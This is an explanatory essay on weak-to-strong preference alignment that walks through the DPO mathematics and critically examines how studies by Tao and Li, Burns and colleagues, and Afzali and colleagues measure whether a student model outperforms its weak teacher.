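# Can a student model outperform its weak teacher under preference alignment?

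## How does a weak model teach a stronger one, and what counts as outperforming it?

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which a language model learns which kinds of answer people favour. Usually, people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the marked ones. Human marking is slow, expensive and inconsistent, so researchers have tried using other models instead, mostly very capable ones. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, a small model, the weak teacher, marks the answers, and a larger model, the student, learns from the marks.

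A student may learn its weak teacher's mistakes along with everything else. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used a teacher with 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and students with up to 13 billion. They concluded that the student "effectively extrapolates beyond imitating the weaker teacher". The strength of that claim depends on what the teacher passes to the student and which two models one compares.

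The question took its present form in December 2023, when Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available to test, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the future system. They thought the large model might learn to reproduce its supervisor's labels, errors included, because it is trained to match them. Or the labels might only direct it towards abilities it had already learned from huge amounts of text. Their experiments covered text classification, chess puzzles and the prediction of human preferences, and the results were poorest for preferences. Tao and Li later studied preferences too, but they graded the answers that the trained models wrote, whereas Burns and colleagues had graded the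 models' predictions of human preferences.

### Preference pairs and direct preference optimization

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y^+$ marked as better, and another answer $y^-$. The simplest way to use the pair is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce $y^+$ and ignores $y^-$. SFT teaches the model what a good answer generally looks like, but not what was wrong with the rejected one.

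Using both answers requires some link between the marks and a notion of quality. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

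A difference of 0 gives even odds, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older procedure, developers use this formula to fit a separate reward model to the marks. They then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of its starting version, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

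Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can do without the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result. For any reward function $r$, the language model that best trades reward against the penalty is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

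$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it has the same value for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. The term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

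$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model so that the implicit reward of $y^+$ exceeds that of $y^-$, by minimising this loss over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

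For each pair, the gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of $y^+$ up and that of $y^-$ down, both with the weight $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)$. The weight is large when $\hat r$ scores $y^-$ above $y^+$ and shrinks once $y^+$ scores higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output can degenerate.

Because $Z(x)$ has dropped out, implicit rewards can be compared between two answers to the same prompt but not across prompts. A model trained with DPO can write answers by sampling from its probabilities, and it can also use its implicit reward to score answers that someone else wrote.

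### The labelling pipeline

Tao and Li ran most of their experiments on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two answers. After dropping samples longer than 512 tokens (word pieces), they had 100,000 pairs for training and 11,000 for testing. They split the training pairs into two non-overlapping parts, which were equal in size in the main experiment. This split lets the teacher label pairs it wasn't trained on, so it has to rely on whatever general rule it has learned, when it could otherwise repeat human labels it had memorised.

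The weak teacher, in most runs OPT-125M from Meta's OPT family, trains on the first part with the human labels. It trains with SFT on the answers that people preferred, then with DPO on the full pairs, using the SFT version as its reference model. Tao and Li then hide the human labels in the second part. They compute the teacher's implicit reward for both answers in each pair, and the weak label marks the answer with the higher reward as the better one.

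The student is trained last. It starts as a base model, which has been trained on a large amount of text but not on preferences, and goes through the same two stages as the teacher. SFT trains it to reproduce the answers the teacher chose, and DPO then trains it on the teacher's labels. When Tao and Li skipped SFT for a student with 1.3 billion parameters, the quality score of its answers fell from 4.84 to 3.83. The base model scores about 2.2 on the same scale.

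One of Tao and Li's answer pairs shows how this works. A user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. Answer A suggests kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. Answer B only asks whether the user means health benefits or nutrients. The crowd worker preferred B, and the weak teacher preferred A. The log-probabilities below are invented, but $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Tao and Li used on this dataset.

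| | Teacher after SFT (reference) | Teacher after DPO | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (names vegetables) | −70 | −62 | +8 | +0.8 |
| Answer B (asks back) | −30 | −32 | −2 | −0.2 |

The rewards differ by 1.0 in A's favor, so the teacher labels A as preferred, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 73% chance of being the better answer. The teacher is still about ten trillion times more likely to write B than A, since B's log-probability is −32 and A's is −62. Most of that gap comes from length, because a long answer's probability is the product of many probabilities below one. The implicit reward removes most of this effect by comparing each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model.

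SFT trains the student on the text of A. Suppose its log-probabilities are then −48 for A and −26 for B. These become the reference values, so at the start of DPO both implicit rewards are zero, the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, and the weight on the pair (leaving aside the constant $\beta$) is 0.5. The update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B. If later steps bring A to −43 and B to −31, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5, the loss falls to 0.31, and the weight falls to 0.27. If other training examples had instead moved the student to a margin of −1.0, the weight would have risen to 0.73 and this pair would have had a larger effect on the update.

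A student trained on the crowd worker's label would get the reverse DPO update from the same two texts. Such conflicts are common in Tao and Li's data, where the weak label matched the human label on only 60.6% of the pairs.

The weak label records only which reward is higher. A margin of 1.0 and a margin of 0.01 yield the same label, although the second is close to a coin toss. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) use the same kind of weak annotator, but when they train the large model they also take into account the annotator's confidence in each label, which the label itself leaves out.

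### The teacher as judge and the teacher as writer

Tao and Li use the teacher only to compare existing answers, though it could in principle also write its own. Both answers in every pair were in the dataset before the teacher existed, so the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. The teacher influences the student only by choosing one answer from each pair, which determines the text used for SFT and the direction of the DPO update.

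Tao and Li replaced the DPO-trained teacher with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, a network that outputs a single number and cannot write at all. The student did equally well, with a quality score of 4.86 against 4.84. So the teacher's ability to write plays no part in the student's training, and its bad prose can't directly affect the student, but its preferences can. If a teacher consistently favours long answers, or answers that name vegetables over answers that ask questions back, tens of thousands of labels will reflect that bias and the student may well learn it.

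The student trains on two answers per prompt that come from elsewhere, with labels from the teacher, which can be wrong, saying which answer is better. A teacher with 125 million parameters writes poorly, so under these conditions it is much easier for the student to write better than the teacher than to outperform the teacher's labels, and the first result should be less surprising. Experiments in which the student trains on text written by the teacher pose a different problem, and results from one kind of experiment do not automatically carry over to the other.

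### Three things "outperform" can mean

#### Student against teacher, as writers

Both models answer the same new prompts, and a third party grades the answers. Human graders would be expensive, so researchers use substitutes.

One substitute is the gold reward, the score an answer gets from a separate reward model that is larger than the teacher and trained on other preference data. A model's gold reward is the average over its answers to the test prompts. For HH-RLHF, Tao and Li's main reward model was built on Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The scale has no natural unit. The student with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 4.84 on the main reward model, but 9.63 and 0.30 on two others they tried. A gold reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others from the same reward model. On the main one, the answers in the dataset that people had preferred average 5.77,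 and those they had rejected average 4.23.

The gold reward model also has biases of its own, so it is an imperfect standard. In the vegetable example, it gives 6.82 to the answer that names vegetables and 3.25 to the one that asks a question back, which matches the weak teacher's preference rather than the human labeller's. The labeller may have been careless, as Tao and Li suggest, and the gold reward model favours the teacher's choice in nearly half of the cases where the teacher disagrees with human labels. But if the teacher and the gold reward model both happen to favour answers full of content, a student that learns this preference will score well for it whether or not users prefer such answers.

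The other substitute is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a grader prefers one model's answer to the other's. Tao and Li drew 100 test prompts at random and had GPT-4 rate both answers from 1 to 10, counting equal ratings as a tie. The two models are level at 50%. With 100 prompts and no ties, chance can move the win rate by about ten points either way, so 55% is no evidence of a difference. The instructions to GPT-4 also list "level of detail" as a quality to reward, which may favor longer answers.

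That the student writes better than its teacher is the least informative of the three results. The student is ten to a hundred times larger and could be expected to write better even before training on the weak labels. To credit the labels, one would have to show how much they improved the student over its own earlier performance.

#### Student against teacher, as judges

In this test, both models pick the better answer in pairs that neither has trained on, and each is scored by how often it matches the human label. The test works for a DPO-trained student because the student has an implicit reward. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models as both teacher and student. The teacher trains on human labels for half of the training data, then labels the other half for the student. The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's. The teacher's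 labels are soft, meaning that the student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to an answer being better (73%, say) and not just from which answer the teacher picks.

Comparing the two models' accuracy on human preference labels is the most direct test of whether the student only imitates its teacher. The student learned from the teacher's verdicts, so if it copied them all, it would have the same accuracy. It can score higher only if it sometimes disagrees with the teacher and is right more often than wrong when it does. Tao and Li call this accuracy "a questionable metric" because the labels are so noisy, which is why they grade written answers. Their objection is fair, but random noise in the labels hurts both models' scores, and it would have to hurt them unequally to reverse their order.

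#### Student against the human-labelled student

The last comparison is between the student and a human-labelled student, rather than the teacher. The human-labelled student is the same base model trained on the same pairs, but with the original human labels. Any difference between the two students is due to the source of the labels or to chance in training. Tao and Li use this comparison in their main evaluation, measuring gold reward and GPT-4 win rate, and it is what they mean when they write that weak feedback can "match or even exceed" human feedback.

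Comparing the student with one trained on human labels is right for someone deciding whether to pay for labels, but it doesn't show whether the student has surpassed its teacher, because it leaves out the teacher's own score. If the student scores 4.84 and the human-labelled student scores 4.63, the teacher could still score 2 or 5. The teacher also learned from some 50,000 human labels in the other half of the data, so the comparison is not purely between machine and human labels.

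### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues put teacher, student and a third model into a single number. The third model is the ceiling: the strong model trained on the true labels, which in preference work means the human-labelled student. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

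If the teacher judges 60% of pairs correctly, the student 66% and the ceiling 75%, then PGR is 6/15, or 40%. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling has 100%. The formula works with accuracy or gold reward, as long as all three scores come from the same test.

PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the absolute size of the gain. In one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the teacher's accuracy was 68.17%, the student's 68.60% and the ceiling's 72.15%. The PGR was about 11%, but the student's accuracy was only 0.43 percentage points higher than the teacher's.

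PGR is more misleading when the teacher and the ceiling are close, because it then exaggerates small differences. Suppose the teacher scores 70.0%, the ceiling 70.1% and the student 71.0%. The student beats its teacher by one point, so its PGR is 1.0/0.1, or 1,000%. If it had scored 69.0%, its PGR would have been −1,000%. With a denominator this small, ordinary variation between training runs can turn a large positive PGR into a large negative one. Le and colleagues got similarly extreme values when a model with 1.7 billion parameters taught one with 8 billion on a dataset about safe answers. One variant of the training had a PGR of 1,537.5%. The plain variant had a PGR of about 1,000%, though its student gained only 0.82 points on its teacher. Both figures fit a gap between teacher and ceiling of roughly 0.08 points, which means the large model with human labels was hardly a better judge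 than the small one. Le and colleagues report PGR so that readers can compare their results with earlier work, but they warn that it takes extreme values when the gap is small and give the raw gain beside it.

PGR also assumes that the ceiling is a true upper limit on performance. Burns and colleagues could reasonably expect true labels to give the best result on most of their tasks. This is less certain with noisy human preferences, and in Tao and Li's main experiment the weak teacher's student scores higher on gold reward than the student trained on human labels. If the teacher's own responses are worse than the human-labelled student's, PGR then exceeds 100%. Such a result shows that the human labels were a poor upper limit, but not how much of the teacher's error the student has avoided.

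## Does a student trained on weak labels perform better than its teacher?

In preference work, the clearest evidence that a student trained on weak labels outperforms its teacher comes from Burns and colleagues, whose students predicted human choices slightly better than their teachers did. Tao and Li's main experiments instead compared a student trained on weak labels with one trained on human labels. The two performed about equally, with the weak-label student usually slightly ahead. The paper's text and tables give no gold reward for the teacher's own answers, so they don't show how far the student surpassed the teacher. Tao and Li used those answers only to test how closely the student's outputs correlated with them.

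The student very probably writes better than the teacher, if only because it is at least ten times larger. Among students trained on the same weak labels, the gold reward rose steadily as model size increased from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

### Weak labels against human labels

In the main experiment, Tao and Li used labels from OPT-125M to train students with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters from the same OPT family. At every size, the student matched or beat its counterpart trained on human labels on gold reward. Tao and Li then tested three newer models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and all three scored higher when trained on weak labels. Weak labels also gave higher scores when they replaced the gold reward model with two others.

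For two of the students, they also tried two other tiny teachers, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M. These are the gold rewards:

| Source of the labels | OPT-1.3B as student | Mistral-7B as student |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

In this dataset, the answers people preferred score about 1.5 points higher than the ones they rejected. OPT-1.3B's lead of 0.21 is about a seventh of that difference, and Mistral-7B's lead of 0.71 is nearly half of it. But Mistral-7B's lead shrinks to 0.08 when the teacher is GPT-Neo-125M, which is the same size as OPT-125M, and OPT-1.3B does slightly worse with GPT-Neo-125M's labels than with human ones. The choice among the three tiny teachers therefore matters about as much as the choice between weak and human labels.

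Tao and Li had GPT-4 compare the two students' answers for five of the models, including Mistral-7B, and the win rates were all close to 50%. With only 100 prompts, these results are consistent with equal performance or a modest lead for either student. They do not confirm the large lead that Mistral-7B has on gold reward.

Tao and Li found the same pattern on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of short summaries that people had compared for quality. The teacher trained on 46,000 of these pairs and labelled another 46,000. At all four OPT sizes, models trained on the weak labels wrote summaries that scored higher than those from models trained on human labels, according to a gold reward model chosen for this dataset.

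These wins are not independent, so counting them up would be misleading. On each dataset, one teacher, using one random split of the data, produced the weak labels for all the students in the main comparisons. If that split happened to produce a good teacher, or an unlucky set of human labels for the other side, it would affect every student's result.

### Is the lead larger than chance?

Tao and Li addressed this by repeating the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits. The average gold reward was 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels, and they give the variances as 0.12 and 0.14. They conclude that their findings are statistically stable. With five runs on each side, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

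$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12}{5} + \frac{0.14}{5}} \approx 0.23$$

The difference is only 0.14, and a gap at least this large would turn up by chance more than half the time if the two kinds of labels were equally good. Tao and Li may have written "variances" when they meant standard deviations. In that case, the standard error would be about 0.08, and a gap this large would still turn up about one time in eight. Both students trained on the same split in each run, so comparing them run by run might give a more precise answer, but the paper includes only the averages.

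These runs support the claim that weak labels can match human labels on this dataset, but not that they exceed them, at least for OPT-1.3B. Even the match is imprecise. If we take the variances as stated, the 95% confidence interval ranges from weak labels leading by about 0.7 to human labels leading by about 0.4.

The quality of the labels is another reason for doubt. The answers the weak teacher chose average 5.63 on the gold reward model, against 5.77 for the answers people chose. People therefore picked slightly better answers by Tao and Li's own standard, and it isn't obvious why a student should learn more from the slightly worse ones.

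### What the gains are measured from

Tao and Li report that, relative to the base model, the student trained on weak labels improved by 2.61 points and the student trained on human labels by 2.41, both OPT-1.3B. An untuned base model is very easy to improve on. It has learned to continue text, and much of what it lacks is the habit of answering questions, which it could learn from almost any reasonable set of answers. Even a student trained only on weak labels that contradicted the human ones gained 1.79 points.

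Tao and Li report scores for DPO without SFT (3.83 with weak labels and 3.77 with human labels) and for the two together, but not for SFT alone. So we can't tell from their numbers how much the student gained from learning which answer was better, and how much just from training on tens of thousands of dialogues.

### Why the size of the teacher hardly matters

With OPT-1.3B as the student, Tao and Li replaced the teacher with OPT-1.3B itself, then with Llama-3-8B. The gold reward barely changed. A student trained on GPT-4's labels did worse than the one trained on labels from OPT-125M.

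OPT-125M had the advantage of training on some 50,000 choices by the same pool of crowd workers, whereas GPT-4 had only a prompt. Part of the task is to learn what these particular people tend to like, and a model can't get that from general ability.

Among trained teachers, large models are only slightly better than small ones at matching human preferences. Afzali and colleagues trained teachers of four sizes from the Qwen2.5 family. Averaged over three sets of preferences, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, agreed with human labels 62.5% of the time, and the largest, with 7 billion, 65.7%. More training data doesn't help much either. OPT-125M's accuracy rose from 60.4% with a tenth of the dataset to 64.8% with three tenths, then stopped rising. Tao and Li likewise found that a teacher trained on a sixteenth of the data still produced a student that performed close to one trained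 on human labels.

On these datasets, the weak teacher is poor at writing responses but judges them nearly as well as models many times its size, which helps explain why its labels work so well. It also leaves a student very little room to surpass the teacher's judgement, however capable the student is.

### A second team repeats the experiment

Afzali and colleagues reran Tao and Li's method as a baseline for their own. They used OPT students again and added Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teacher got 30% of the human labels instead of half, and the students trained for five passes over the data instead of one.

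They also changed the score. Their gold reward accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the fully trained student's answer gets a higher gold reward than the SFT model's answer, so 50% means that DPO added nothing after SFT. This fills the gap in Tao and Li's results by isolating what DPO adds.

Gold reward accuracy is a poor way to compare weak labels with human labels, though. SFT trains on the answers marked as better, so the weakly labelled and human-labelled students start DPO from different models. Afzali and colleagues describe scoring each student against its own SFT model. If DPO raises one student's gold reward from 4.0 to 5.0 and another's from 5.0 to 5.5, the first might well have the higher gold reward accuracy even though it writes worse answers. Afzali and colleagues also warn that larger students may score lower because their SFT models have less room to improve.

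With that in mind, these are their results, averaged over four student sizes in each row:

| Students | Dataset | Human labels | Weak labels | Weak labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | HH-RLHF | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| OPT | TL;DR | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | HH-RLHF | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | TL;DR | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

In three of the four rows, plain weak labels are level with human labels or about a point ahead. The exception is OPT on TL;DR, where human labels are five points ahead. Tao and Li reported the opposite for the same four students, dataset and gold reward model. The 50.0% average in the OPT row means that DPO on weak labels did not help these students on average, and it made the smallest one worse, at 44.7%. Both findings could be true, because Tao and Li's scores combine the effects of SFT and DPO, so gains from SFT could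 hide a lack of gains from DPO.

Afzali and colleagues also tested the largest students (13 and 14 billion parameters) with DPO and two of its variants on HH-RLHF, TL;DR and UltraFeedback. Across all of these, the students averaged 65.7% with plain weak labels and 65.8% with what they call human labels. That name is misleading for UltraFeedback, whose original labels come from GPT-4's scores.

#### A teacher that was barely better than chance

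Parity with human labels looks odd given how inaccurate the teacher was. Afzali and colleagues found that the teacher, OPT-125M trained by Tao and Li's method, agreed with the human labels on 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Tao and Li reported 60.6%.

The smaller share of training labels is unlikely to account for all of this, because the same small model reached 63.8% on the same data when Afzali and colleagues trained it as an ordinary reward model. One possible cause is how they determined which answer the teacher preferred. They give the usual implicit reward in an appendix, but in the main text they write that the teacher prefers whichever answer has the higher probability. A teacher used that way would favour short answers, such as the brief question in the vegetable example, almost regardless of content. It isn't clear whether they ran the experiment this way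 or only described it this way. If they ran it this way, their baseline is not a fair rerun of Tao and Li's method.

In either case, students trained on these near-random labels did about as well on HH-RLHF as students trained on human labels. The human labels may be so noisy that they carry little more information than the near-random ones. Or gold reward accuracy may depend only slightly on label quality, especially when each student has a different starting point. Either explanation would make matching the results of human labels less impressive than it first appears.

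### Weighting labels by confidence

The method that Afzali and colleagues propose gives more weight to the labels that the teacher is confident about. Their teacher is a reward model that gives each answer a score. If the answer it prefers leads by a margin $m$, they multiply that pair's contribution to the student's loss by

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(m) - 0.5\big)$$

This weight is 0 when the teacher has no preference and approaches 1 as the margin grows. A margin of 1.0 gives a weight of 0.46, and a margin of 0.01 gives 0.005.

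The idea of weighting pairs came from an experiment in which students were trained on only the 30% of pairs that the teacher labeled most confidently. On HH-RLHF, OPT-1.3B then reached 67.7%, compared with 65.9% when trained on all the weak labels and 64.4% on all the human labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 71.3%, 63.2% and 61.8%. Weighting did better still, and it doesn't require a cutoff, which would have to differ between datasets.

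Averaged over their tests, the largest students scored about 3.3 points higher with confidence weighting than with either human labels or plain weak labels. The paper reports these as relative gains of 5% and 5.2%. The comparison with plain weak labels doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the weighted version also had a more accurate teacher (a reward model with 63.8% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for the plain version). The experiment with the top 30% is better evidence because it used the same teacher throughout.

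Gains also tend to shrink as the student grows. For Qwen2.5 on HH-RLHF, the lead over human labels falls from 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.8 points at 14 billion, where plain weak labels do slightly better than weighted ones. For OPT on TL;DR, a lead of 5.8 points becomes a deficit of 0.4. OPT students show no clear trend on HH-RLHF. The decline is a problem if confidence weighting is meant to help small models supervise much larger ones, although some of it may occur because large students have less room to improve.

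There are two reasons to doubt differences of this size. First, Afzali and colleagues trained each student only once, citing the cost. The standard deviations they report, mostly between one and five points, come from splitting the test prompts into three groups, so they leave out variation between training runs. Second, two of the paper's tables give different scores for the same students, with no explanation. OPT-1.3B trained on human labels for HH-RLHF scores 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in the other, and all the weak-label results for that student fall between these figures. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two scores are 71.1% and 61.8%. These discrepancies of seven and nine points are larger than most of the effects under discussion.

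The paper's most striking claim is that a student trained on weighted labels from a teacher that saw 20% of the human labels outperforms one trained on all of them, but the difference is only 0.6 points (70.3% against 69.7%). The evidence is somewhat stronger when the teacher is trained on 30%. Its students then beat those trained on all the human labels by an average of 2.4 points for OPT-1.3B and 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, though the OPT-1.3B student falls two points behind on the full HH-RLHF data.

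Two further checks avoid some of these problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, Afzali and colleagues compared the gold rewards of the confidence-weighted student and the human-labelled student prompt by prompt, so the difference in SFT models doesn't matter. The weighted student won more than half the time on all four sets of prompts. They also had GPT-4 judge the largest students' answers, and confidence weighting again had the best average under each of the three training objectives.

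GPT-4 and the gold reward model appear to disagree on whether DPO improved the answers at all. For OPT-13B on HH-RLHF, the gold reward model scored the DPO-trained models above their SFT models on about 57% of prompts, both with human labels and with plain weak labels. GPT-4's win rates for the same two models were around 44%. Afzali and colleagues describe these win rates as comparisons with the SFT model. If so, DPO made the answers worse by GPT-4's judgments.

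The teacher's usefulness also depends on which answers it labels. In one experiment, a Qwen2.5 student with three billion parameters generated new pairs of answers throughout its training, and the weak teacher labelled them during the run. On HH-RLHF, the student reached 56.3% with plain labels and 55.1% with weighting, compared with 85.3% when a publicly available reward model labelled the answers. That reward model was also built on a model with half a billion parameters, so the teacher's size can't explain the gap. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between the student's answers and the older answers used to train the teacher.

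### Student and teacher as judges

Burns and colleagues compared students with their teachers on the human preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The students were only slightly better than their teachers at predicting the human choice. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was typically about 10%, and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. On the text classification tasks, PGR was often over 50% for the largest students. Passing the labels up through a chain of intermediate models had improved results on chess, but it didn't on preferences.

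A PGR of 10% means that human labels produced a much better judge than weak labels did. Tao and Li conclude the opposite from their own results, and they give two reasons for preferring them. One is that Burns and colleagues studied only simpler tasks, where the output is a number or a category. This is mostly fair, although the chess models did have to produce a move. Judging answers and writing them are different skills, so a student could learn to write just as well from weak labels as from human labels and still be worse at predicting what people choose.

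Their other reason is the noise in the human labels. If the errors are random, though, this doesn't explain the low PGR. Suppose a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random. A model that picks the truly better answer with probability $a$ will then match the labels with probability

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

So noise shrinks every difference between two models by the same factor, $1-2e$. The factor cancels in PGR, which divides one difference by another. For example, if a teacher, a student and a ceiling model have true accuracies of 70%, 72% and 90%, and a quarter of the labels are wrong, the models would appear to score 60%, 61% and 70%. The PGR is 10% with or without the noise. Noise makes the PGR estimate less precise but doesn't push it down.

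Systematic errors, however, could bias the PGR. If the labellers often preferred, say, confident answers to correct ones, a model trained on their labels would learn the same preference and get credit for it on the test. The ceiling would then be too high and the PGR too low. The teacher was also trained on human labels and would get some of the same credit, but a small model may learn the preference less strongly. Tao and Li are right about errors of this kind, but the same problem applies equally to their gold reward model.

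The two sets of results may conflict less than Tao and Li suggest. Burns and colleagues tested very large gaps in ability, up to a GPT-2-level model teaching a GPT-3.5-level one, and the larger models were clearly better judges on their data. On HH-RLHF, a teacher with half a billion parameters judges nearly as well as one with seven billion. With so small a gap, one would expect weak and human labels to produce similar students, and an experiment on such data can't show much about teachers that are far weaker than their students.

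Neither Tao and Li nor Afzali and colleagues report how often their students, used as judges, agree with human labels. They could have computed this rate from the implicit rewards of the models they had already trained and compared it with the teacher's 60.6% or 52.1%.

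## How was the student's likeness to its teacher measured?

Tao and Li measured the likeness indirectly, without comparing the student's answers to the teacher's. For each test prompt, they scored how closely the student's answer and the weak teacher's answer each resembled the one that people had preferred in the dataset. Then they calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. Their claim that the student extrapolates beyond its teacher depends on this test, which they report in two paragraphs and two scatter plots in an appendix.

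### From answers to a correlation

The student, the human-labelled student and the weak teacher each write an answer of up to 256 tokens to every prompt in the HH-RLHF test set. The models choose their words with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so a model would answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt.

Each new answer then gets a score for its similarity to the answer the crowd worker preferred. On the scatter plots, every prompt is one point, with the student's score on the horizontal axis and the other model's score on the vertical axis. If $s_i$ is the student's score on prompt $i$, $t_i$ is the other model's score, and $\bar s$ and $\bar t$ are their averages, then

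$$R^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(t_i-\bar t)\right)^2}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

R² is 1 when all the points lie on a sloping straight line and 0 when one model's scores don't help predict the other's in a straight-line fit.

Suppose there were only four prompts. The answers and scores below are invented.

| Prompt | Answer people preferred | Student's answer | Student's score | Teacher's answer | Teacher's score |
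|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I boil an egg? | Ten minutes for a firm yolk. | About ten minutes gives a firm yolk. | 0.8 | Boil it for ten minutes. | 0.7 |
| How do I get out a wine stain? | Blot it, then cover it with salt. | Dab it dry and put salt on it. | 0.7 | Wine is made from grapes. | 0.3 |
| Can you suggest a film? | What sort of films do you like? | Try *Casablanca*. | 0.3 | I went to the cinema on Friday. | 0.3 |
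| Can I eat raw cookie dough? | Better not, raw flour and eggs can make you ill. | Yes, it's perfectly safe. | 0.3 | Yes, it is safe. | 0.3 |

These four points give an R² of 0.49. The two models' answers to the film question have nothing in common, while on the cookie dough question the student makes the same mistake as the teacher in nearly the same words. Both prompts still produce the same point on the plot, because all four answers are equally unlike the ones people preferred. Telling the two cases apart would require comparing the student's answer directly with the teacher's.

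The plots that Tao and Li title "Agreement" are based only on what the models write. They don't show whether two models give the same verdict on the same pair. The test doesn't use the teacher's verdicts, which are all that the student learned from the teacher.

### What BLEURT measures

Tao and Li measured similarity with BLEURT, a Google tool that grades machine-written text against a reference text. Older tools of this kind count the words the two texts share. Google Research argues in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* that such counts favour texts that look like the reference on the surface and penalise paraphrases. BLEURT's developers instead trained a language model on a public collection of human ratings, so that its score would reflect similarity of meaning. The model reads both texts together and returns a single number, which in the current version usually lies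 between 0 (random output) and 1 (perfect output).

Tao and Li describe a different calculation, "a cosine similarity based on the BLUERT embedding" (the misspelling is theirs). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

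BLEURT reads both texts together and calculates its score from a single embedding of the pair. A cosine needs a separate embedding for each text, so BLEURT as published doesn't calculate one. Tao and Li may have used ordinary BLEURT scores and described them loosely, or they may have run each text through the model separately and calculated the cosines themselves. Ordinary scores seem more likely, since the published software returns them directly. The plotted values, from about 0.1 to 1.0, would fit either explanation.

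BLEURT's score was trained to match human ratings, but the cosine between two of its embeddings was not, so a high cosine could reflect topic or length more. The test has the same structure with either measure.

BLEURT is also less suited to open questions, which can have many good answers with little in common. Its developers tested it on translation and on turning data into sentences, where a good reference largely determines what the output should contain. If the vegetable example had been in the test set, a model that recommended kale and broccoli would probably have scored low on similarity even if its advice was good, because the crowd worker's preferred reply asked a question back.

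Tao and Li introduce the test as a check on "generation quality", which makes sense only if answers get better as they become more like the preferred one. That may be roughly true for weak students. But Tao and Li's Mistral-7B student has a higher average gold reward than the answers people preferred, so by that measure many of its answers would have to get worse to resemble the preferred ones more closely.

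Finally, BLEURT scores are noisy for individual texts, which is why users normally average them over a whole test set. A correlation across prompts uses each score separately, so the noise remains.

### The two results

| Models compared | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Student and human-labelled student | 0.5789 | 0.76 |
| Student and weak teacher | 0.4888 | 0.70 |

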